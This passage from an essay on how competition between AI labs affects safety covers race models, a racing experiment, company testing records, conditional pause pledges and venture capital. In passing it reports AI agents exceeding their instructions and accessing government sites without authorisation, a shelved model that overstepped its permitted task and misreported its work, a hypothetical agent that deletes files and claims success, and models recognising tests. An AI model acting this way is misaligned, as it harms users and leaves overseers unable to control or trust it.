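- **Less hazard.** This lab creates only one Nth of the hazard, so its delay lowers H by V ÷ N and raises its payoff by about that percentage.
- **Later rewards.** Waiting a month costs it r, or 0.25%.
- **Worse odds.** Its chance of the prize falls by κ × p × (1 − p), which is 1.67 percentage points for three level labs. The prize is worth 3B, so the lab loses 0.05B out of an expected 2B, or 2.5%. In symbols, the loss is κ(N − 1)π ÷ N.

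The lab accepts the month if the gain at least covers the two losses, so that V ÷ N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π ÷ N. Multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With Gan's numbers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or about 8.3% a month.

A common rule, which sets the same research share for every lab, changes the calculation. All the labs now wait together, so H falls by the whole of V. They still get their rewards a month later, which costs them r. But nobody falls behind, so nobody's odds change, and the labs as a group gain from the extra month whenever

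V ≥ r

which is 0.25% a month. A racing lab therefore demands 33 times as much safety from a month of delay as the same labs would demand together.

In Gan's main case, V is high when the labs move fast and falls as they slow down, because labs that have waited longer know more about safety and have less hazard left to remove. Racing labs settle at a pace where V is 8.3%. They use 50% of their compute for capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under the common rule, they keep slowing until V is 0.25%, and they finish in 69 months with a 6% risk.

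The common rule leaves capability research with only 0.06% of compute, but that need not mean a complete halt. If compute doubles every six months, it grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, and by the end 0.06% of it is more than a lab's whole supply at the start. Gan does not address whether investors would keep paying for that growth while the labs held back their research.

### How much of the gap comes from the contest

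Racing labs require a larger benefit before they accept a month of delay, for two reasons. Each ignores the hazard it creates for the others (an externality), and each wants to get ahead in the contest for the prize. Gan separates the two effects by removing one at a time. For example, the contest would disappear if a head start did not improve a lab's odds of winning, or if every lab published its findings immediately so that none could get ahead.

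| Case | Least V for which labs accept another month | Share of compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Externality removed, contest kept | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Contest removed, externality kept | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
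| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | the limit decides | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If we remove the contest first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%. That is 63 of the 69 points between racing and the common rule, so the contest appears to account for 91% of the gap. If we remove the externality first, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then takes away the remaining 27 points, or 39% of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

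The order in which the two causes are removed matters because each strengthens the other. Because of the contest, a lab loses 2.5% of its payoff if it delays by a month. A V of 2.5% makes up for that loss if the lab counts all the hazard it creates, but V has to be 7.5% if it counts only a third. Neither cause alone would produce anything like the full race, so the claim that the contest causes nine tenths of the danger is true for only one of the two orders.

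Adding labs makes the race faster. With two labs, each demands a V of 5.0% and spends 11% of its compute on capability research, and the risk is 53%. With four, each demands 10.6% and spends 95%, the most the model allows, and the risk is 81%. This result agrees with that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although each of Gan's labs brings its own compute instead of sharing a fixed pool. Gan assumes here that an extra lab adds no hazard merely by existing. If each lab does add its own hazard, the labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

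### Testing the numbers

The 75% is an input that Gan takes, along with the 18 months and the three labs, from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. The figure is that group's judgement and nobody has measured it, though the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has given the same figure for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. If the starting risk were low, the 69-point gap would have to be much smaller.

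Gan therefore also runs the model with a risk of 25%. The common rule then lowers that risk to about 4%. Racing labs demand 6.9 times as much from a month as they would if they acted together, instead of 33 times. The contest accounts for 69% of the gap if we remove it first and 20% if we remove it second. The average is 44%, so the externality is the larger cause.

Gan's explanation of the race does not hold when the starting risk is below about 12%. At 10%, a month of delay is worth only 0.63% to racing labs, less than the 0.75% they would demand even if a head start won them nothing, so they would spend more than half their compute on capability research with or without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers have found median risk estimates of 5% to 10%, as Gan notes, though those estimates don't assume a takeoff as fast as the one in Gan's model. A common rule would still slow the labs,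 because 0.63% is more than the 0.25% they would require if they decided together.

The speed of the race is another input. Gan assumes that racing labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research, then picks the κ that makes this their best choice. The model is therefore not evidence that labs race at this speed, or that the contest between them is strong. In a weaker contest, with κ half as large, the labs would spend 8% on capability research and run a 49% risk. The assumed share of 50% may be roughly right, or even low. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan reports that, according to one frontier lab's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes safety research and internal use.

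The fitted κ also implies that a short lead gives only a small advantage. A lab one month ahead of two level rivals has a 35% chance of the prize instead of 33%, so the model does not need a market in which the first to arrive takes everything. To test whether even that advantage is too large, researchers would have to measure how much business a lab keeps after its rivals catch up.

Gan also fixes safety effort at 5% of compute. This restriction is necessary because labs in the model earn nothing from serving customers and would otherwise move their customers' compute into safety research. Because safety effort is fixed, the model can't show that racing makes labs put less effort into safety, which is the central result of the other two models. Gan's racing labs are less safe because they leave less time for safety research.

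If every lab had to raise the share of its compute spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall only to 54%, because racing labs would also raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, taking the compute from their customers. Labs would also speed up if safety research became a quarter more productive. The risk would then fall from 75% to 66%, rather than to the 63% it would reach if they kept to the same speed.

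The model's results all depend on safety knowledge growing over time. Without that growth, a delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. In the main case, Gan assumes that safety knowledge grows at the same rate however capable the models are, and that half of the growth needs no dedicated compute. Many safety researchers would dispute the first assumption, because they learn most from studying the newest models. If they are right, they would learn less from several years with weaker models than Gan assumes, and the 69-month wait would reduce the risk by less.

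The labs' payoff also leaves out the benefits to customers. A common rule that lasts almost six years would delay whatever medicines and cheaper goods the best AI could provide. Nor does the payoff include the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone outside the labs, which would favor a longer delay. So a 69-month delay would be best for the labs as a group, but the best delay for society could be shorter or longer. With a rule that allowed only a 12-month delay, customers would lose much less, but the risk would still be 47%.

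Even so, the comparison between the two conditions holds, because Nr + κ(N − 1)π is greater than r whenever there is more than one lab, whatever the starting risk and however weak the contest. If a month of delay reduces a danger that the labs share, each lab will turn down some delays that would leave all of them better off. Nobody has measured the numbers that determine how long those delays would be or how much danger they would remove.

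## When competition leaves safety unharmed or improves it

The race models above, including Gan's, leave out how labs respond to one another. A lab that would never slow down alone might do so if its rival did. Labs can also lose customers over a bad product. Three models published in 2026 each include one of these effects, and in all three, competition sometimes leaves safety unharmed or even improves it.

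### Stopping when the other side stops

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that improve their technology at the same constant rate until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster depends on the more advanced of the two technologies, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they keep earning profits from the technology they have built.

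Each firm therefore compares how fast further progress raises its profit with its yearly chance of losing everything. If progress adds 20% a year to profit and that chance is 10%, the firm does better by continuing. If the chance rises to 30%, the firm would rather stop, but only if its rival stops too, because stopping alone would lose customers without removing the danger. This resembles the version of the two-lab game in which trust might be enough. Some company heads describe their position this way. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed.

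Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the technology ends up between two points. The lower is where a monopolist, a firm whose rival never started, would stop. The upper is where a firm would stop if it wrongly assumed that its rival's technology would stay at its present level. That assumption makes the firm as optimistic as possible about further progress, so once even this firm would stop, no firm has a reason to continue. A firm that stops at the upper point can also count on its rival to follow, because the rival sees that it could end the danger by stopping and that continuing is no longer worth the risk.

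In one example, a firm's profit is its market share multiplied by a prize that grows with its own technology. Progress raises the prize by 30% a year, and a firm level with its rival would also gain market share at a rate of 50% a year if the rival stood still. The hazard of a disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. Level firms have reason to continue until the hazard reaches 80% (30% + 50%), after about 3.5 years. A monopolist has little market share left to gain, so it stops after 1.9 years. The chance of a disaster along the way is 44% for the monopolist and 78% for level firms that continue until the hazard reaches 80%.

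Competition can therefore still do a lot of harm within these limits. It does no harm when the two points coincide, which happens if a rival's technology doesn't change how much a firm gains from its own progress. For example, if both firms kept half the market whatever they built, each would stop after one year, as a monopolist would. The same is true if a rival's progress reduces a firm's profit by the same percentage however good the firm's own technology is. The firm then earns less than it would without a rival, but another year of progress still raises its profit by the same percentage.

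A higher hazard brings both points forward, so these firms respond to danger. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' race, by contrast, firms in a crowded market keep going even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Small dangers are harder to escape in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because neither firm stops if the hazard always stays below the gain from progress, and a disaster is then eventually certain.

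The monopolist's stopping point is not necessarily safe for the public either, because the firm counts only its own lost profit. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. If AI systems already in use could still cause a disaster, stopping would only keep the risk from growing. With the numbers above, the monopolist would then continue for 3 years instead of 1.9, and there would be no upper limit on how long the two rivals might continue.

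### When news of a stop arrives late

Suppose instead that a firm finds out only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the danger is already so great that both firms would do best to stop immediately. The hazard rate is 1 a year, which gives a 63% chance of disaster within the first year of racing. Each firm currently earns 1 a year and discounts the future at 10%. A firm's own progress adds 50% a year to its profit, and its rival's progress takes off 25%.

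Stopping together is worth 10 to each firm, and racing for ever is worth 1.2. If news that a firm has stopped takes a year on average to reach its rival, the firm that stops first can expect 4.7, because the rival pulls ahead and a disaster may still happen. A firm that carries on until it hears that its rival has stopped can expect 6.9. Stopping first is much better than racing for ever, but stopping second is better still, so each firm holds out hoping the other will stop first, a situation game theorists call a *war of attrition*.

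Firms hold out for less time when news travels faster. With an average delay of one month, stopping first is worth 9.1 and stopping second 9.6, so a firm gains little by holding out. Once news travels fast enough, the technology goes past the upper point by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay. If news is very slow, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. In this example, that takes an average delay of 15 years or more, because racing is so dangerous that a firm will stop first even if it must wait a long time for its rival to follow.

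Faster news can also do harm if the firms distrust each other. Suppose each thinks its rival may be a fanatic that will never stop. Both could plan to stop on a set date, but each would be tempted to carry on until it had proof that the other had stopped. Waiting years for that proof would be dangerous, because the hazard continues in the meantime. When proof takes only months, waiting carries little risk, so each firm waits and neither stops. Yet faster news also helps a firm that stops alone, because a reasonable rival will follow it sooner.

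Which effect is stronger depends on how much the firms trust each other. Suppose each sees an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If each firm takes more than about 2.3 years to learn what the other has done, they can stop together on the set date, though they may also race forever. If it takes between seven months and 2.3 years, they always race to disaster. If it takes less than seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, and the firms no longer always race forever.

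This harmful middle range exists only if each firm puts the chance at between about 7% and 12%, or between 34% and 42% if the hazard is 0.6 a year instead of 1. Faster monitoring therefore backfires only in a narrow band of distrust, but nobody knows where that band lies for real labs. Real labs can also restart after stopping, which the model rules out.

### Releasing too early, or letting a rival go first

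Companies rarely stop developing a technology for good, but they often have to decide whether to release a product now or test it for longer. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that make this decision over two periods. A firm that releases at once finds out whether its model is safe and can withdraw it if it isn't, but only after the model has caused a catastrophe. A firm that tests first gives up one period's sales, and its tests may miss a fault. If only one firm releases early, its first-mover advantage lets it keep more than half the market when its rival enters. The two firms' models may also share flaws, especially if the firms build them in similar ways.

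Suppose a safe model would earn a monopolist 100 a period, an unsafe one would cost it 100, and a model has a 55% chance of being unsafe. Releasing now loses 10 on average (45 − 55). If tests catch every fault, the firms learn nothing extra from an early release, so their combined profit is highest if they test. But suppose a firm that releases alone keeps 80% of the market. The table shows one firm's expected profit over both periods, calculated from Choi and colleagues' formulas.

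| What the two firms do | Profit if flaws are independent | Profit if flaws are shared |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | 34.9 | 22.5 |
| This firm releases now, its rival tests | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| This firm tests, its rival releases now | 28.8 | 9.0 |
| Both release now | 29.9 | 17.5 |

With independent flaws, each firm does best to copy its rival, so both may test or both may release early for fear of missing out. With shared flaws, releasing early gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does, so both firms end up with 17.5 instead of the 22.5 they would get if both tested, which is the prisoner's dilemma again. This happens because a latecomer with a safe model always faces an established rival whose model is also safe, whereas a rival with independent flaws may have had to withdraw. If the first firm to release keeps only 60% of the market, neither firm has a reason to release early,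 whether the flaws are shared or independent.

Imperfect tests can produce the opposite mistake, where firms hold back even though both would do better by releasing. Suppose two firms' models share the same flaws, the chance that they are unsafe is 60%, tests miss a quarter of unsafe models, and a firm that releases alone keeps 60% of the market. Each firm expects a payoff of 10 if both release now and 6.9 if both test. But if only one releases, it expects 4, while the firm that waits expects 16 because it learns from its rival's release whether its own model is safe. Waiting is therefore better for each firm whatever the other does, so both wait.

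This delay lowers the firms' profits, but it may be good for everyone else. With these numbers, the public is better off if both firms wait, provided that the harm to society from a catastrophe is more than about 1.2 times the value of a safe model to firms and customers in one period. In that case competition improves safety, because each firm would rather let its rival take the risk.

The firms' choices also depend on how much they must pay for the harm they do. Suppose a safe model brings a firm 1 and its customers C, while an unsafe one costs society D, of which the firm pays L. If p is the chance that the model is unsafe, the firm weighs (1 − p) against p × L. Society weighs (1 − p) × (1 + C) against p × D. The two comparisons always agree when

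L = D ÷ (1 + C)

If customers gain 3 for every 1 that the firm earns, and a catastrophe costs 100, the right liability for the firm is 25. A firm that had to pay all 100 would be too cautious, because it would bear all the harm but collect only a quarter of the benefit.

Under this condition, a monopolist releases a model when it is best for society, and so do two firms that decide together. Competing firms may still release too early, since each wants the larger market share. Choi and colleagues therefore also recommend policies that weaken first-mover advantages or make models less alike, with direct regulation where these fall short. They assume that a firm can withdraw a faulty model before it does more damage. This is reasonable for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but not for open weights, which nobody can recall.

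### Competing for customers with safer products

Choi and colleagues take the safety of each model as given. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, asks how much companies would pay to improve it. In Tsoy's setup, an "upstream" provider sells access to a language model to several "downstream" firms, which build products on it and compete for customers. The firms are, for example, travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Each such accident costs the agency money, through a damaged reputation or a fine. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for more safety training, which makes accidents rarer.

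An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The industry gains little when customers change agency, so competing agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit. Firms in a patent race overspend for the same reason, but the agencies' extra money goes into safety. Tsoy's formulas imply that with five agencies whose services are moderately close substitutes (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), an agency gains 2.3 times as much from a small cut in its own costs as the industry does.

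More competitors don't necessarily mean more safety, because each new agency leaves the others with fewer sales and so less to gain from preventing accidents. With the same degree of substitution, an agency gains about a third less from cutting its accident costs when there are five agencies than when there are two. The provider can make up for this if it has many clients, because its training makes the model safer for all of them.

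But the provider may spend too little on safety training. It pays for the training before it negotiates its fees, so it receives only part of what the training is worth to its clients. If the training costs 60 and is worth 100 to the clients, but the provider can recover only 50 through higher fees, it won't do the training. The clients would be willing to pay more as a group, but each negotiates alone. Tsoy suggests in an appendix that competition between several providers would lower their fees without changing how much they invest in safety, as long as clients find it costly to switch. If that is right, competition between frontier labs wouldn't change this shortfall.

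### Who suffers the harm

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the agencies invest in safety only because accidents cost them money. Competition can reduce a harm if customers notice it and will pay to avoid it, because a safer product then wins sales. If the harm falls on people who aren't customers, the developer may lose no sales. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who never consented. The disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model falls between these cases because it harms both the firms and the public.

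Competition may still reduce a harm to outsiders as a side effect. According to *Power Couple?* (2026), two developers who share a market may each earn less from making their models more capable. This gives them less reason to scale up, which can limit carbon emissions. This effect depends on the size of the market and does not come from customer demand for lower emissions.

Competition may reduce accidents such as a coding agent deleting a client's files, because the client suffers the loss, usually knows which tool caused it and can switch to another. But such accidents may be too rare for a client to compare products. If one agent destroys files once in 10,000 tasks and another once in 20,000, a company that runs 500 tasks a year will probably see no accident with either. It will choose on price and speed, and the safer agent's developer will earn nothing extra unless somebody publishes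 reliable accident rates. If an agent deletes a file and reports that all went well, the client may even blame its own staff.

Many clients will also buy the agent from a software company that uses another developer's model. That company has a good reason to add backups and have the agent ask for confirmation before deleting files. On Tsoy's account, the developer has a weaker reason to train the model not to delete them. If the files are a hospital's patient records, some of the harm falls on patients, who had no say in the choice of agent. Competition should make these accidents rarer, but it will do most to prevent those that are frequent and easy to see.

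Markets are harder to defend when a model helps someone attack a third party, because competition then gives developers a reason to be less careful. The attacker is a satisfied customer, and the victim may never have dealt with the developer. Safeguards can also reduce sales, because a filter strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes refuse security researchers and other honest users, who can switch to a less careful rival. The attacker can switch too, so one developer's safeguards may protect the victim very little.

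Some safeguards protect both customers and strangers, and developers can charge for them. For example, a model that ignores malicious instructions hidden in a web page protects the client who uses it and anyone the attacker hoped to reach through that client. When the attacker is the one using the model, the developer can't charge them for refusing to help, so it needs another reason to refuse, such as its own principles, other customers' disapproval or the law.

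Disapproval and liability both depend on somebody tracing the attack to the model, which a competent attacker will try to prevent. If courts can trace only one attack in five, the payment in each traced case has to be five times as large to have the same effect. For a big enough attack, that payment would be more than the developer owns, and raising it further would give the developer no more reason to take care.

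## What developers have done under competitive pressure

In the models, whether competition makes developers careless depends on assumptions that cannot be checked mathematically. Evidence about behaviour can help, but it is limited mainly to an experiment in which volunteers played a racing game for small sums of money and the records of a few companies.

### A race between strangers

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people through the website Prolific and analysed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. Each person received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

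The participants played in pairs, each as a company in a technology race. In every round, both chose between "safe", which moved them forward one step, and "unsafe", which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Players got 1 unit each if both chose safe and 2 each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and nobody knew which round would be the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

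Only the winner could then suffer a "setback" and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen the unsafe option.

When the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, two players who chose safe in all nine rounds would earn 59 units each, while two who always chose unsafe would earn about 7 each on average. A player who chose unsafe just once, against a rival who never did, would win outright with a 10% risk of a setback, and would earn about 99 on average. Each player therefore gains by taking slightly more risk than the other.

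Players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. At the 90% maximum, a winner who took risks at the average rate had about an even chance of losing everything. The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60% and that a separate gambling task would identify the risk-takers.

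The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. The odds of an unsafe choice (its probability divided by that of a safe one) were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. This result comes from an analysis the researchers added after their planned tests failed. In their planned regression, which accounts for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the comparable effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

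The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is just significant if the analysis includes each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048), but not if it doesn't (p = 0.113). Among players whose own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and those who were ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again. That may be because unsafe choices had put them ahead.

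Players in this game faced a very different situation from a frontier lab's. They risked only their own small winnings, while an AI company can harm people who never agreed to the risk. A company also has months to decide and must consider regulators and its reputation. More importantly, every participant had a rival, so the experiment can suggest how people react to a competitor's risk-taking, but not whether they would have been more careful without a competitor.

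### Testing times and safety reports

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after what it described as six months of work to make the model safer. In July 2024, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week to meet a May launch date, the day before Google's annual developer conference.

The *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers of the o3 model had less than a week to test it, which people familiar with the process blamed on competition. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its process more efficient.

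These accounts are mostly anonymous and concern one company, so they can't establish a trend across the industry. They also cover only the testing done just before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes separate precautions for research, internal use and public release. A developer that finds faults early may need less time for testing at the end.

Late safety reports are easier to document, because anyone can compare the dates. Developers normally publish a report, known as a system card or model card, on a new model's risks and test results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI published its card for Grok 4 in August, more than a month after release. When a report is late, people are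 using the model before outsiders can check the test results. A late report doesn't prove that the model was released untested, and Google said it had tested Gemini before release.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a risky model needs. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it wrote that it "may adjust" these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly, and that it would keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

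Anthropic had already put a similar condition into its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2024. If a rival was about to pass a danger threshold without proper safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its model would then add little to the risk. The 2026 revision went further, according to Sabina Nong of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. She says in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that Anthropic had once promised to pause unilaterally if it crossed certain thresholds, but that now "they're only going to consider such pauses if their competitors do the same". Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Nong's team found that OpenAI had attached similar conditions, and that Google DeepMind and Meta had dropped their pledges to pause.

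The two kinds of condition could have different effects. If three labs all adopt OpenAI's clause, their safeguards stay in place until one lab drops its own, and the other two must then still be more careful than that lab. If each lab will instead pause only if the others do, all three could sincerely want to stop without any of them doing so. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can avoid this outcome if each quickly sees when the other has stopped. But Krishan reports that the institute's reviewers complained that the labs' calls for a joint pause specified neither what would trigger it nor who would judge.

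These clauses are the most direct evidence in the company record that competition weakens safety commitments, because the companies themselves give their rivals' behaviour as the reason. The clauses can reasonably be defended on the grounds that a pause by one lab may achieve little, and that an honest conditional promise is better than an absolute one the company would break. A company can also be more careful than its policy requires. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after its AI agents exceeded their instructions.

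### How outsiders grade the companies

The latest independent safety grades for AI companies are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where an A+ is 4.3). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Meta got a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. In existential safety, which includes plans for keeping very capable AI under human control, no company scored above a D+ and six of the nine got an F.

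I would not read these grades as measurements of how dangerous the companies' products are.

Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, so a company earns credit for publishing more, regardless of how its models behave. The experts also have to combine very different kinds of evidence into one mark. The institute has a position of its own, since its chair, Max Tegmark, wants binding safety standards for every company. It also gave Han funding to study safety in AI races.

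The three companies with the best grades are also the three competing most closely for the lead. That fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the weaker teams take the greater risks, better than the idea that the fiercest competitors are the least careful. But the grades may also reflect money, since richer companies can afford larger safety teams. Tegmark told Krishan that the top three might be ahead because they are American, or because they are the richest and have been at it longest, and declined to guess which.

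### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within the task it had permission to do and the other of whether it accurately reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). Jain said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

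OpenAI gave up a release that was weeks away even though it had close rivals, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition leaves labs no choice. OpenAI lost fairly little, though, because GPT-6 Astra was still level with its best rivals and GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months. The decision might have been harder if the company had been a year behind.

OpenAI also had other reasons to be careful. Japan Today reports that the company had recently disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also both dangerous and a bad product. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make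 it.

Developers advertise safety when a lack of it would hurt their customers. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it told customers that the model was harder to trick with hidden malicious instructions than any other frontier model. This suggests that Anthropic expected businesses to care about such attacks. It is harder to tell how much businesses pay for protection, because the most reliable model is often also the most capable one, and the bill doesn't list reliability and capability separately.

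### Is there a race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful company at the frontier can start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its safety practices so as not to look worse to customers, staff and governments. Their best example is the safety framework, a document in which a developer describes the dangers it will test for and the safeguards it will then apply. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but governments were also asking for these documents at the time.

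| Date | What companies did | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 2023 | Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy | Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its AI summit |
| December 2023 | OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework | |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind published its framework, and 16 companies promised to publish one | Britain and South Korea obtained that promise at a summit in Seoul |
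| February 2025 | Meta published a framework and xAI a draft | The deadline agreed in Seoul arrived |
| August to September 2025 | | EU duties for developers of general-purpose models began, and California passed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks |

Anthropic acted before any law required it to, and its example probably made it easier for governments to ask other companies to do the same. For the companies that published in 2025, the promise made in Seoul is at least as good an explanation as a desire to match Anthropic.

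Anthropic added stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent in July. American law did not require either step. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, or both companies' models may have reached the same level of ability within two months of each other, leading the companies to apply policies they had already written.

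In 2026 OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners", soon after Anthropic had restricted access to its own most advanced models. *AISN #77* reports that the American government had asked for both restrictions (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), though an outsider could easily have thought OpenAI was imitating Anthropic.

Companies can also copy each other in loosening restrictions. Krishan reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. People disagree about whether military work makes AI less safe, and Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract in February 2026 rather than allow unrestricted use. Still, the reversals look much like what a race to the top would produce, except that the companies loosened restrictions instead of tightening them.

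A better test of the idea is whether companies keep a safety practice once it puts them at a disadvantage. Publishing a framework requires little sacrifice from a frontier developer, and the practice has spread. A company that kept a promise to stop work while its competitors continued could lose its place at the frontier, and by 2026 the leading labs had made such promises conditional or dropped them. This suggests that companies readily copy safety practices that demand little of them, but need more than a good example to adopt the most demanding ones.

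### What else could explain the record

Shorter testing does not always mean that competition has made a lab less careful. A lab that cuts its final tests from six months to two weeks may be hurrying to beat a rival. But it may also have automated the checks, so that two weeks now cover what used to take six months, or its new model may differ so little from the last one that most of the old results still apply.

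The timing of the cuts would help show whether competitive pressure or better tools caused them. If tests become shorter when a rival is about to launch and longer when none is, pressure is the more likely cause, whereas better tools should shorten tests steadily. GPT-4o's one-week test fits the first pattern, but it is a single case. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a lab needs better tools just to be as confident in the results as before.

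The same caution applies to evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI may have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra out of concern for the public, but it could also have done so for fear of regulators or angry customers. If it did so because it was competing for customers, competition improved safety in this case.

The closest we can get to observing OpenAI without rivals is to look at it in 2019, when it had no product to sell. It took nine months to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse. Five years later, it moved much faster with GPT-4o. But by then it also had paying customers, large investors and more experience of how people misuse such models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of competition. Adding a group of players without rivals to Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment would isolate that effect, though only among volunteers playing for a few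 pounds.

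## How venture capital chooses what gets built

OpenAI gained large investors as well as rivals between GPT-2 and GPT-4o, and investors can change how careful a company is even when it has no competitors. Venture capital is money for young companies that still earn little and will probably fail. Venture investors decide which technologies get a chance, and how they make money leads them to welcome some risks that lenders and other owners would refuse.

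### How a fund works

A venture capital firm raises most of its money from pension funds, university endowments, insurers and rich families. These *limited partners* put money into a fund and leave the decisions to the firm's partners. A fund usually lasts ten years, sometimes a year or two longer. The firm chooses companies in the first few years, then helps them grow and sells its stakes to a bigger company or on the stock market. It typically charges about 2% of the fund each year and keeps about 20% of any profit. Such a fund is poorly suited to research that needs fifteen years to earn anything, however valuable that research might become.

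A few companies produce much of the return on venture capital. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined American start-ups that first received venture money between 1985 and 2009. About 55% ended at a loss, while the 6% that returned more than five times what investors had put in produced about half of the total gross return.

Suppose a $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Eleven return $1 million each, eight return $14 million each, and one returns $125 million. The fund gets back $248 million, a gain of about 9.5% a year over ten years. If the best company had returned nothing, the gain would have been about 2% a year. If the eleven failures had each returned the full $5 million, the fund would have received only $44 million more. Partners in such a fund therefore worry less about backing a failure than about missing the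 one big success.

Venture capitalists can't reliably predict which companies will earn the highest returns. Kerr and colleagues compared the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm gave companies when they first invested with the eventual returns. The correlation was only 0.1, where 1 would be perfect foresight and 0 would be none. Sequoia Capital bought a stake in Google for $12.5 million in 1999 that was worth more than $4 billion by 2005, but a partner at another well-known firm had declined to meet Google's founders.

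### Paying in stages

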